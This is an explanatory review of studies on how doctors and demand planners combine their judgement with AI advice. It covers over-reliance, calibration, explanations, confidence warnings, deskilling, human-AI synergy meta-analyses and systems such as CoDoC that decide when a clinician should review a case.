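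The physicians' mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment. An average physician gave the drug to about 35 patients and withheld it from about 25, which was enough to see that untreated patients did just as well. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the recovery rate among patients who took the drug, so many physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered and disregarded the untreated ones. Some may have understood "effectiveness" that way, in which case they answered a different question from the one the researchers scored.

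Physicians who considered the AI reliable, or viewed AI favourably in general, were no more likely to follow the labels when deciding whom to treat. Vinas and colleagues measured these attitudes only in the first experiment. They also note that they never told participants whether the AI had been validated, so participants probably assumed it had. Doctors learn to follow tested protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and those who knew a system was experimental might have examined the results more closely.

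Because the AI's labels were never informative, these experiments measure how physicians respond to a bad system, but not whether the same physicians would have trusted a good one more. They do show that fast feedback isn't enough for people to recognize a bad system if they don't make the right comparison.

### Knowing one's own accuracy

A professional choosing between her own answer and the AI's needs to know roughly how reliable her own is. If she overestimates its reliability, she will override too often, as the optimistic demand planners did when they raised accurate forecasts.

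Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for this pattern among all 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. He treated any probability above 50% as a diagnosis that the finding was present, so a radiologist who gave a finding a 10% chance counted as 90% confident that it was absent. He then compared each radiologist's average confidence with her accuracy when she worked without AI. A smaller gap meant better calibration.

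Suppose two radiologists are each right about 90% of findings. One is 92% confident on average and the other 99%, so their gaps are 2 and 9 points. Martin found that among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with smaller gaps gained more from AI. An improvement of one standard deviation in calibration went with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points. That is about the size of the average gain for everyone, since accuracy across 15 findings rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. (The earlier result of no average benefit concerned the error in radiologists' probabilities for two broad findings.)

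Radiologists' calibration predicted how much they gained from AI only after Martin controlled for accuracy, because the more accurate radiologists were usually also better calibrated and had less room to improve. The association between accuracy alone and the gain just missed statistical significance, but less accurate radiologists clearly gained more once he controlled for calibration.

The result is suggestive but fragile. The association with calibration stayed positive when Martin changed the reference standard or used different groups of radiologists, but it lost statistical significance in several of these checks and when he used a finer measure that compared predicted and actual rates within ranges of probability. He had not preregistered the analysis, and he was trying to reproduce findings from a study of online participants that he had co-written. The data also can't show whether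 training a radiologist to judge her own accuracy better would increase her gain.

Someone can be well calibrated in this sense and still fail to recognise errors. A radiologist who is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time has no gap between confidence and accuracy, but her confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. She may have a sensible general policy for using the AI without knowing when to depart from it.

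### Explanations

An explanation could help a doctor judge a particular piece of advice. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia and its heatmap highlights the patient's shoulder, the doctor has a reason to reject the diagnosis.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether clinicians can tell when an AI is wrong. In the study, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some AI predictions came from a normal model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, give any patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased model could highlight irrelevant parts of the image.

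Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The heatmaps therefore recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and that difference could easily be chance. Its confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with reliable protection.

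Dermatologists have responded more favourably to explanations designed to resemble their own reasoning. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations in text and marked regions of the image increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, compared with an AI that gave no explanation. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), also reported improved accuracy. But trusting a good AI more can raise average accuracy even if dermatologists get no better at spotting its mistakes, so the improvement doesn't show that the explanations exposed them.

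Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, examined correct and incorrect AI advice separately. They compared advice on photographs of skin that paired the AI's answer with one of four additions: the model's confidence, a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main figures from the published version.

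In the first experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's advice.

| Type of advice | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
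| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Types of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. This is consistent with explanations making people trust the AI more without helping them detect its errors. Written explanations still gave the best overall result, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than an answer with no explanation once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

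### Were the doctors really resistant?

In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task. The doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, with no patient history. The AI was right about four-fifths of the time. When it was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that expertise had protected the doctors.

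However, the doctors had little accuracy to lose, since their first diagnosis without AI was correct only 11.5% of the time. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would score the same as before. To measure how well doctors resisted the AI's errors, researchers would have to count how often they adopted its wrong diagnoses.

The doctors also made limited use of good advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right in about a third of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60%. Many doctors apparently listed the AI's diagnosis as a possibility but didn't put it first. This caution would limit the harm from bad advice even if the doctors couldn't tell which advice was bad.

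Xu and colleagues also classified people as "deferential" if they answered correctly only on photographs the AI got right. This label has a similar weakness, because it can fit a doctor who never looked at the AI's advice. If she had an 11.5% chance of being right about each photograph the AI got wrong, and there were two or three such photographs, she would miss all of them about 70% to 80% of the time and could be labelled deferential. Doctors labelled deferential were less accurate before seeing the AI's advice, but the definition makes that likely, since someone who is usually wrong unaided will seldom correct the AI.

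On the same task, 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This suggests that experience makes people trust AI less, but it is weaker evidence that experience makes them better at telling good advice from bad.

Written explanations improved the doctors' accuracy the least, by 17.7 percentage points compared with 25.8 for the bare answer, although this difference was not statistically significant. But they made the doctors' confidence match their accuracy better, which looks more like better judgement. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, this correlation persisted with written explanations but weakened with the other types of advice.

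The reported significance levels imply that the higher correlation is based on comparing only about 26 doctors with one another. If so, the more confident doctors tended to be more accurate, but each doctor may not have known which of her own diagnoses to doubt. A follow-up could test whether she did by comparing her confidence in her correct and incorrect diagnoses.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

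A simpler aid is to have people form their own opinion first. Xu and colleagues had some participants answer, then see the AI's advice and reconsider. Others saw the advice from the start, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

Whether people saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer made no clear difference to final accuracy among either doctors or the public. People who saw the advice first did worse when it was wrong, so they presumably did better when it was right. When the advice came with a written explanation, showing it first raised the share of doctors classified as deferential by 19 percentage points. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia University's DBMI, Xu describes this as a form of automation bias that affects even physicians. The researchers recommend letting the human answer first, but their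 evidence from doctors depends partly on a doubtful measure of deference.

The trial by Everett and colleagues also found no clear difference in overall scores between doctors who answered before consulting GPT-4 and those who answered after. Neither trial suggests that answering first makes an accurate AI more useful on average. Answering first may still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

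Answering first is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms on 199 online participants, who chose ingredient changes to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Participants who had to answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or click to request it followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

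People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so busy professionals might look for ways around them. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The experiment tested lay people on a task about food, so it is weak evidence about experts, who usually form their own opinion before they see any advice.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tried the answer-first method with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The method seems to have made them more attached to their own answers but no better at judging the AI's.

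Reaching their own answer first also doesn't guarantee that professionals will think carefully about the AI's. All the radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed formed an opinion before opening the AI's result, but only those in the chest department regularly investigated disagreements with it.

### Warnings and confidence signals

General warnings about AI may not be enough. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial of planted errors, doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI critically, yet errors in the advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The researchers' next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings attached to particular recommendations.

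Again, three of the six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 contained planted errors. Half of the 72 physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation.

According to the trial's registry entry, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to produce the signal.

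- **Red** meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests.
- **Orange** meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- **Green** meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most promising result for any of these aids, because the warnings give the doctor a separate assessment of whether the advice is correct, which a heatmap usually doesn't provide.

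But the overall score combines cases with correct and incorrect advice. If the warnings had no effect on the three cases with correct advice, the physicians must have gained about 15 points on the other three. Or the warnings might have made them more suspicious of all the advice. A gain of 20 points on the cases with errors and a loss of 4.8 on the others also averages 7.6.

These two possibilities have different consequences outside the trial, where far fewer than half the recommendations should contain serious errors. If one in twenty does, the warnings would raise the average score by about 0.8 points in the first case and lower it by about 3.6 points in the second.

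The signals may also work less well on errors that language models make themselves. The researchers inserted the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was not rating mistakes made by a version of itself. It might be more confident in those mistakes, and models from other companies may share some of them. A green light on a wrong diagnosis could then make a doctor less likely to question it. The physicians saw the accuracy figure and the colours together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

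Even if the warnings do improve error detection, some of the improvement comes from the extra models. A hospital could use the same signal to send doubtful recommendations to a second doctor, instead of relying on the first doctor to respond to a coloured warning. Comparing the two arrangements would show whether the first doctor adds anything to the warning.

A trial registered with the University of California, San Francisco, has a more informative design. It varies whether the AI's advice is misleading and whether doctors see the AI's uncertainty. The researchers plan to test whether showing the uncertainty has a different effect when the advice is misleading. They calculated that they need 100 participants.

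### Whether the skill lasts

To catch an AI's mistakes, a doctor generally needs the skill to do the task without it. If she practises less because the AI does part of the work, she may gradually become worse at correcting it, even if she could spot its errors at first.

The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and doctors often measure the quality of colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one.

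*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

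A fall of 6 percentage points is large, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. There were no comparison centres that went without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in other ways. The centres were also much busier in the second period, when they carried out 1,382 colonoscopies (734 of them with AI), up from 795, and hurried or tired doctors find fewer adenomas.

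The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with the tool, which is also lower than the 28.4% they found before it arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so the rate would probably have risen if nothing else had changed. Either the doctors' own search had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients or working conditions were different.

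Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively when it was switched off. That would be just as bad for the patients they examined then, but easier to reverse, perhaps with regular practice without AI. A stronger study would switch off the tool at randomly chosen centres and measure whether detection recovered.

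Working with AI can also teach people. This may have happened at the Kenyan clinics that used AI Consult, where clinicians triggered fewer red warnings over time. AI Consult checked plans that clinicians had already written, so they kept practising the task themselves, whereas the colonoscopy tool marks polyps while the doctor is still looking for them.

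## Whether professional and AI together beat the better of the two

A doctor can keep her skills, catch some of an AI's errors and still be less accurate than the AI alone, because she also rejects some of its correct answers. Her results may look good or bad depending on what a study compares them with.

In Qazi's first trial of trained doctors, those without AI scored 43%, those with it scored 71%, and the AI alone scored about 83%. These figures fit two possible news headlines: "AI helps doctors", which compares doctors with and without the AI, and "Doctors make AI worse", which compares doctors using the AI with the AI alone.

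*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that only the first comparison matters for clinical practice, because regulators require human oversight. This is reasonable if the AI can't legally decide alone. But anyone considering changing that rule needs the second comparison, and so does a company free to follow its sales forecasts automatically.

### When people are better than the AI, and when they are worse

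In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it "human augmentation" when a person with AI does better than the person alone. They call it "human-AI synergy" only when the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. They describe an earlier study that kept the design, participant pool and accuracy of the AI advice the same across different tasks.

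| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people in both tasks, but people and AI together beat the better of the two only in the bird task. They reached 90% accuracy there, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, people working alone did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for correcting the AI.

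Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
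| The same, where people alone were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the reversal could happen even if people judged advice equally well in both situations. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 30 cases, each with two possible answers. She switches to the AI's answer in half the cases where the AI is right and a tenth of those where she is right.

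- **She is the better of the two.** She is right in 20 of the 30 cases and the AI in 10. By switching she gains 5 correct answers and loses 2, so she beats her own unaided score by 3.
- **The AI is better.** It is right in 20 cases and she is right in 10. She gains 10 and loses 1, which puts her 9 above her unaided score. The AI alone would have been 10 above it.

A professional starts from her own answer whether she or the AI is more accurate. If she is less accurate, she has to switch to the AI's answer very often to match its accuracy. The chest X-ray radiologists gave their own judgement nearly full weight and the AI's evidence about a quarter, so they would have had this problem with any AI much better than they were.

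Using the better of the two as the baseline may also exaggerate the losses slightly. When two scores are close, the higher one is often higher partly by luck. If a person and an AI are equally accurate, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the higher score will on average be about 1.7 points too high. This can't explain large losses, but it makes small ones less certain.

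The results behind these averages also differed greatly between experiments. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (+0.19), though this gain could be due to chance. Only about 10% of the results came from these creative tasks.

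### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think the 2024 result is too pessimistic. They re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

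Results with this feedback averaged +0.12 against the better of the two, and results without it averaged −0.17. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without), perhaps because people can use feedback to learn which explanations to believe. But no experiment varied only the feedback, and the +0.30 average is based on just 24 results, with an interval that includes zero. The physicians who treated Vinas's fictitious patients also had immediate feedback and still didn't notice that an AI's labels were meaningless.

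The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read papers and extract the results. Their October 2026 update covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35).

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update reported how the AI performed alone, so the rest can't show whether people made the AI worse. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage. Experiments that divided the work between person and AI had better results on both comparisons, though they may have differed in other ways.

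### The argument that doctors will make AI worse

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports the strongest version of this argument in medicine. It comes from *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors, a doctor who checks its work is more likely to add errors than remove them. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some areas of medicine by 2030.

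The essay relies partly on the 2024 meta-analysis, which included at least 20 experiments in medicine. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which, according to Medical Economics, teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This appears to be a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises it less starkly, saying that AI generally improved clinicians' performance but that the team beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected.

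A hospital might still want a doctor who adds nothing to the AI's accuracy, because she can talk to the patient and take responsibility, but a doctor who lowers that accuracy causes missed diagnoses. The 2024 meta-analysis found that adding a human lowered performance where the AI was the better of the two, but most of its experiments were not about medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians using language models and found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. In the Everett trial, where every doctor received a full answer from GPT-4, doctors with AI scored only slightly below GPT-4 alone.

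Most of the essay's other evidence compares AI with doctors working without it. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system solved about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as physicians, but the physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. These studies support the claim that AI is overtaking doctors at diagnosis, but they don't show what happens when a doctor reviews the AI's answer.

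Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

### Replies to the argument

The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026) that physicians have to stay involved because health care is about people, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. His argument is about what patients want and doesn't address the claim that doctors' overrides lower accuracy.

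Other objections concern the evidence. Researchers often choose difficult cases with a known answer, and an AI that excels at these may do less well with patients who have ordinary complaints. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons of physicians and AI use simulated cases and structured summaries. However, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study in which an AI also beat doctors on real emergency department records.

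The AI in that study worked from text alone, while a doctor at the bedside can also see and hear the patient. Vignette trials remove this advantage, so they leave out overrides based on information only the doctor has.

Some trials deliberately put errors in the AI's recommendations. This makes their results hard to apply to practice, though it doesn't necessarily make doctors look worse. In Qazi's second trial, half of the recommendations given to one group contained errors, which made that AI easy to improve on. A doctor who improved on it could still reduce accuracy when working with a good AI in a clinic.

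Scores may also measure the wrong thing. In imaging studies, an answer often counts as correct if it matches experts' label for the image. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI ranked above 78% of radiologists by one set of labels but around the middle by another. Ranji's broader objection to the *JAMA* essay, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, is that choosing the right test or following a guideline doesn't guarantee that the patient gets better. He cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, where the notes improved but the rate of treatment failure did not clearly change.

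That trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit to patients, so it supports running larger trials more than it counts against AI. The objection also applies to doctors who use AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. There is little evidence on whether patients live longer or recover faster with AI alone, a doctor alone or both.

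### Letting a system choose who decides

If people often choose the wrong AI answers to override, one solution is to let a system decide instead. Google researchers designed CoDoC, which chooses between the AI and the clinician for each case. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2023.

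CoDoC uses only the score from an existing diagnostic AI, not the image. It learns from old cases which scores mean that a case should go to a clinician.

1. The hospital collects three facts about each old case: the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true answer, such as a biopsy result.
2. For each level of the score, the software estimates how often the clinician and the AI are right, separately for sick and healthy patients.
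3. It calculates how sensitivity and specificity would change if clinicians decided all cases with that score.
4. It weighs the two changes according to how much the hospital cares about each, and sends those cases to clinicians if the total is positive.

If λ is the weight on sensitivity, between 0 and 1, the total is

λ × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − λ) × (change in specificity).

Here is a made-up example with two ranges of scores, both low enough for the AI to clear everyone.

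| | Just below the cut-off | Very low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers in this range | 8% | 1% |
| Share of all healthy women in this range | 2% | 70% |
| Clinician would flag, among those with cancer | 75% | 50% |
| Clinician would flag, among healthy women | 10% | 8% |
| Change in sensitivity if clinicians decide | +6.0 points | +0.5 points |
| Change in specificity if clinicians decide | −0.2 points | −5.6 points |

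With equal weights, the total is +2.9 for the first range and −2.55 for the second. CoDoC would send cases in the first range to clinicians and leave those in the second to the AI. Clinicians read their cases without the AI's advice, so they can't double-count its evidence as the chest X-ray radiologists did.

The second step is difficult because a hospital may have only a few dozen cancers to learn from. Many cut-offs can then fit the old cases equally well but work differently on new ones. Dvijotham and colleagues reduce this problem by smoothing their estimates, so that each estimate also draws on cases with similar scores. Smoothing did better than a simple search for cut-offs when there were few old cases, but made almost no difference when there were many.

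### How well CoDoC did on past cases

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women whose mammograms had gone through routine double reading. If CoDoC had decided which scans needed double reading and left the rest to the AI, recalls would have fallen from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and the cancer detection rate would have stayed the same. Radiologists would have done 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1. With another setting, sensitivity would have risen from 67.6% to 71.0% without a meaningful loss of specificity.

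On a set of American mammograms scored by a different AI, CoDoC raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9% at the same sensitivity. The sensitivity estimate is uncertain because the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using images from nearly 24,000 people screened in Bangladesh. All five systems did better than the radiologists, but CoDoC still improved three of them, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points. A less accurate person can therefore help a more accurate AI if a separate system decides which cases go to the person.

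CoDoC could not improve the two best systems. It gained almost nothing even when the researchers let it learn from the test cases, which should have given it an unfair advantage. The radiologists were presumably right about some cases that these systems got wrong, but the AI's score was not useful for identifying those cases.

These were simulations that combined decisions already on record, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical setting hypothetical. No radiologist in the tests worked with only the doubtful scans. One who did would see cancer more often than usual, and might start recalling more women.

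Researchers have since built language models that pass doubtful medical cases to clinicians in a similar way. Agarwal and colleagues' calculation for chest X-rays also favoured dividing cases between AI and radiologists, but it too used past readings. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious arrangement in live screening, in which a radiologist read every scan and the AI score determined whether a second reader did too.

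### Combining separate answers

A hospital could also collect the doctor's answer and the AI's separately and let a formula combine them. Berger and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found that such combinations beat both the person and the AI. In the chest X-ray experiment, an optimal formula would also have beaten the AI, even though showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not help them on average.

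analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a test with more than 2,100 written cases and five language models. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians, but people often knew the right answer when the AI failed. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, which seems to describe the same research, reports that combining the diagnoses of one clinician and one model was more accurate than using either alone.

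The researchers simulated these groups from recorded diagnoses. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* says it is uncertain whether medical staff and patients would accept such a system. If a doctor receives the combined answer as advice, she can still override it, just as she can override the AI's advice, even though the combined answer is more accurate.

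### Correcting a planner's changes afterwards

In demand planning, the computer can correct the planner's changes to its forecast, which reverses the usual order. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, calls this "integrative judgment learning". The software looks for bias in the planner's past changes and adjusts new ones to correct for it.

A simple version uses only one number, the share of a planner's change to keep. Suppose that when planners raised the computer's forecast in the past, sales exceeded that forecast by about half as much as the planners had expected. If the computer now forecasts 100 units and a planner enters 140, the software keeps half of her increase and forecasts 120.

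In the notation used earlier for the computer's error (ε) and the planner's change (η), the share of the change that minimises the variance of the error is

−cov(ε, η) / var(η).

For the planner who always knew whether a forecast was 10 units too high or too low, but changed it by 40, the formula gives a share of 0.25. The software then reduces each change from 40 to 10, which removes the error entirely. If a planner's changes have no relation to the computer's errors, the share is 0 and the software ignores them.

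Merchants in the 2025 spare-parts experiment would have gained much less from scaling down their changes. Their covariance of −2,065 and variance of 2,361 give a share of about 0.87, so the changes were already close to the right size on average. Scaling them down to that share would have reduced the error variance by about 1,806 instead of 1,770.

Van Hove cites Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, as the evidence for this method. He says the method beat ordinary adjustment and other ways of combining judgement with a forecast in the laboratory and, in most cases, in the field. He works for a company that sells forecasting and decision software, so he has an interest in the result.

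In Brau and colleagues' own new method, "Human-Guided Learning", the algorithm learns during training how much weight to give the planner's judgement, instead of correcting her final number afterwards. They found it more accurate than ordinary adjustment and about as accurate as integrative judgment learning. Neither account describes a company that ordered its stock from the corrected forecasts, so the evidence covers accuracy but not how planners react when software changes their numbers. For example, a planner may double her increases if she learns that the software will halve them.

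*Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement into statistical demand forecasting* estimated higher profits when the forecasting system integrated human judgement than under a more restrictive approach. But these estimates came from a model that calculated how much stock to send to each point of sale.

### When the AI meets unfamiliar cases

All of these arrangements learn from the past, but they have different weaknesses when something new appears. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that most radiology tools can diagnose only abnormalities that were common in their training data, and that they often do worse outside the conditions they were tested in.

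An AI may give an unfamiliar image a confident score, and CoDoC would then leave the case to the AI without a clinician seeing it. A scan that the AI correctly clears of tuberculosis might also show a tumour that the AI was never trained to find. Under free override a doctor sees every case, but may still miss what the AI missed. The experienced British readers found far fewer of the cancers an AI had missed when they could see its output than when they could not.

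CoDoC can adapt to a new group of patients once a hospital has enough local results. A mammography AI became less accurate when Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to an American population it had not been trained on. They retrained CoDoC on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, and it then outperformed both the AI and the radiologists. Although CoDoC was not given patients' ages, in the British records it also sent more women over 70 to radiologists, presumably because the AI's scores for them were more often in the doubtful range. But a hospital that leaves most cases to the AI no longer learns what a clinician would have decided in those cases. It would have to keep sending a random sample of them to clinicians to notice new problems.

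A formula that combines answers includes the doctor's opinion, but weights it by how accurate it was on past cases. If she recognises a rare disease that five AI models all miss for the same reason, their answers may outweigh hers.

Correcting planners' changes has a similar drawback. Suppose a competitor's shop burns down and a planner rightly doubles a forecast from 100 to 200. Software that has learned to halve increases will cut it to 150, and the planner's shop will run out of stock. This is Meehl's broken leg case again, except that the formula is applied after the person's judgment. A company could exempt changes based on a specific event if someone verifies the event before the order goes out.
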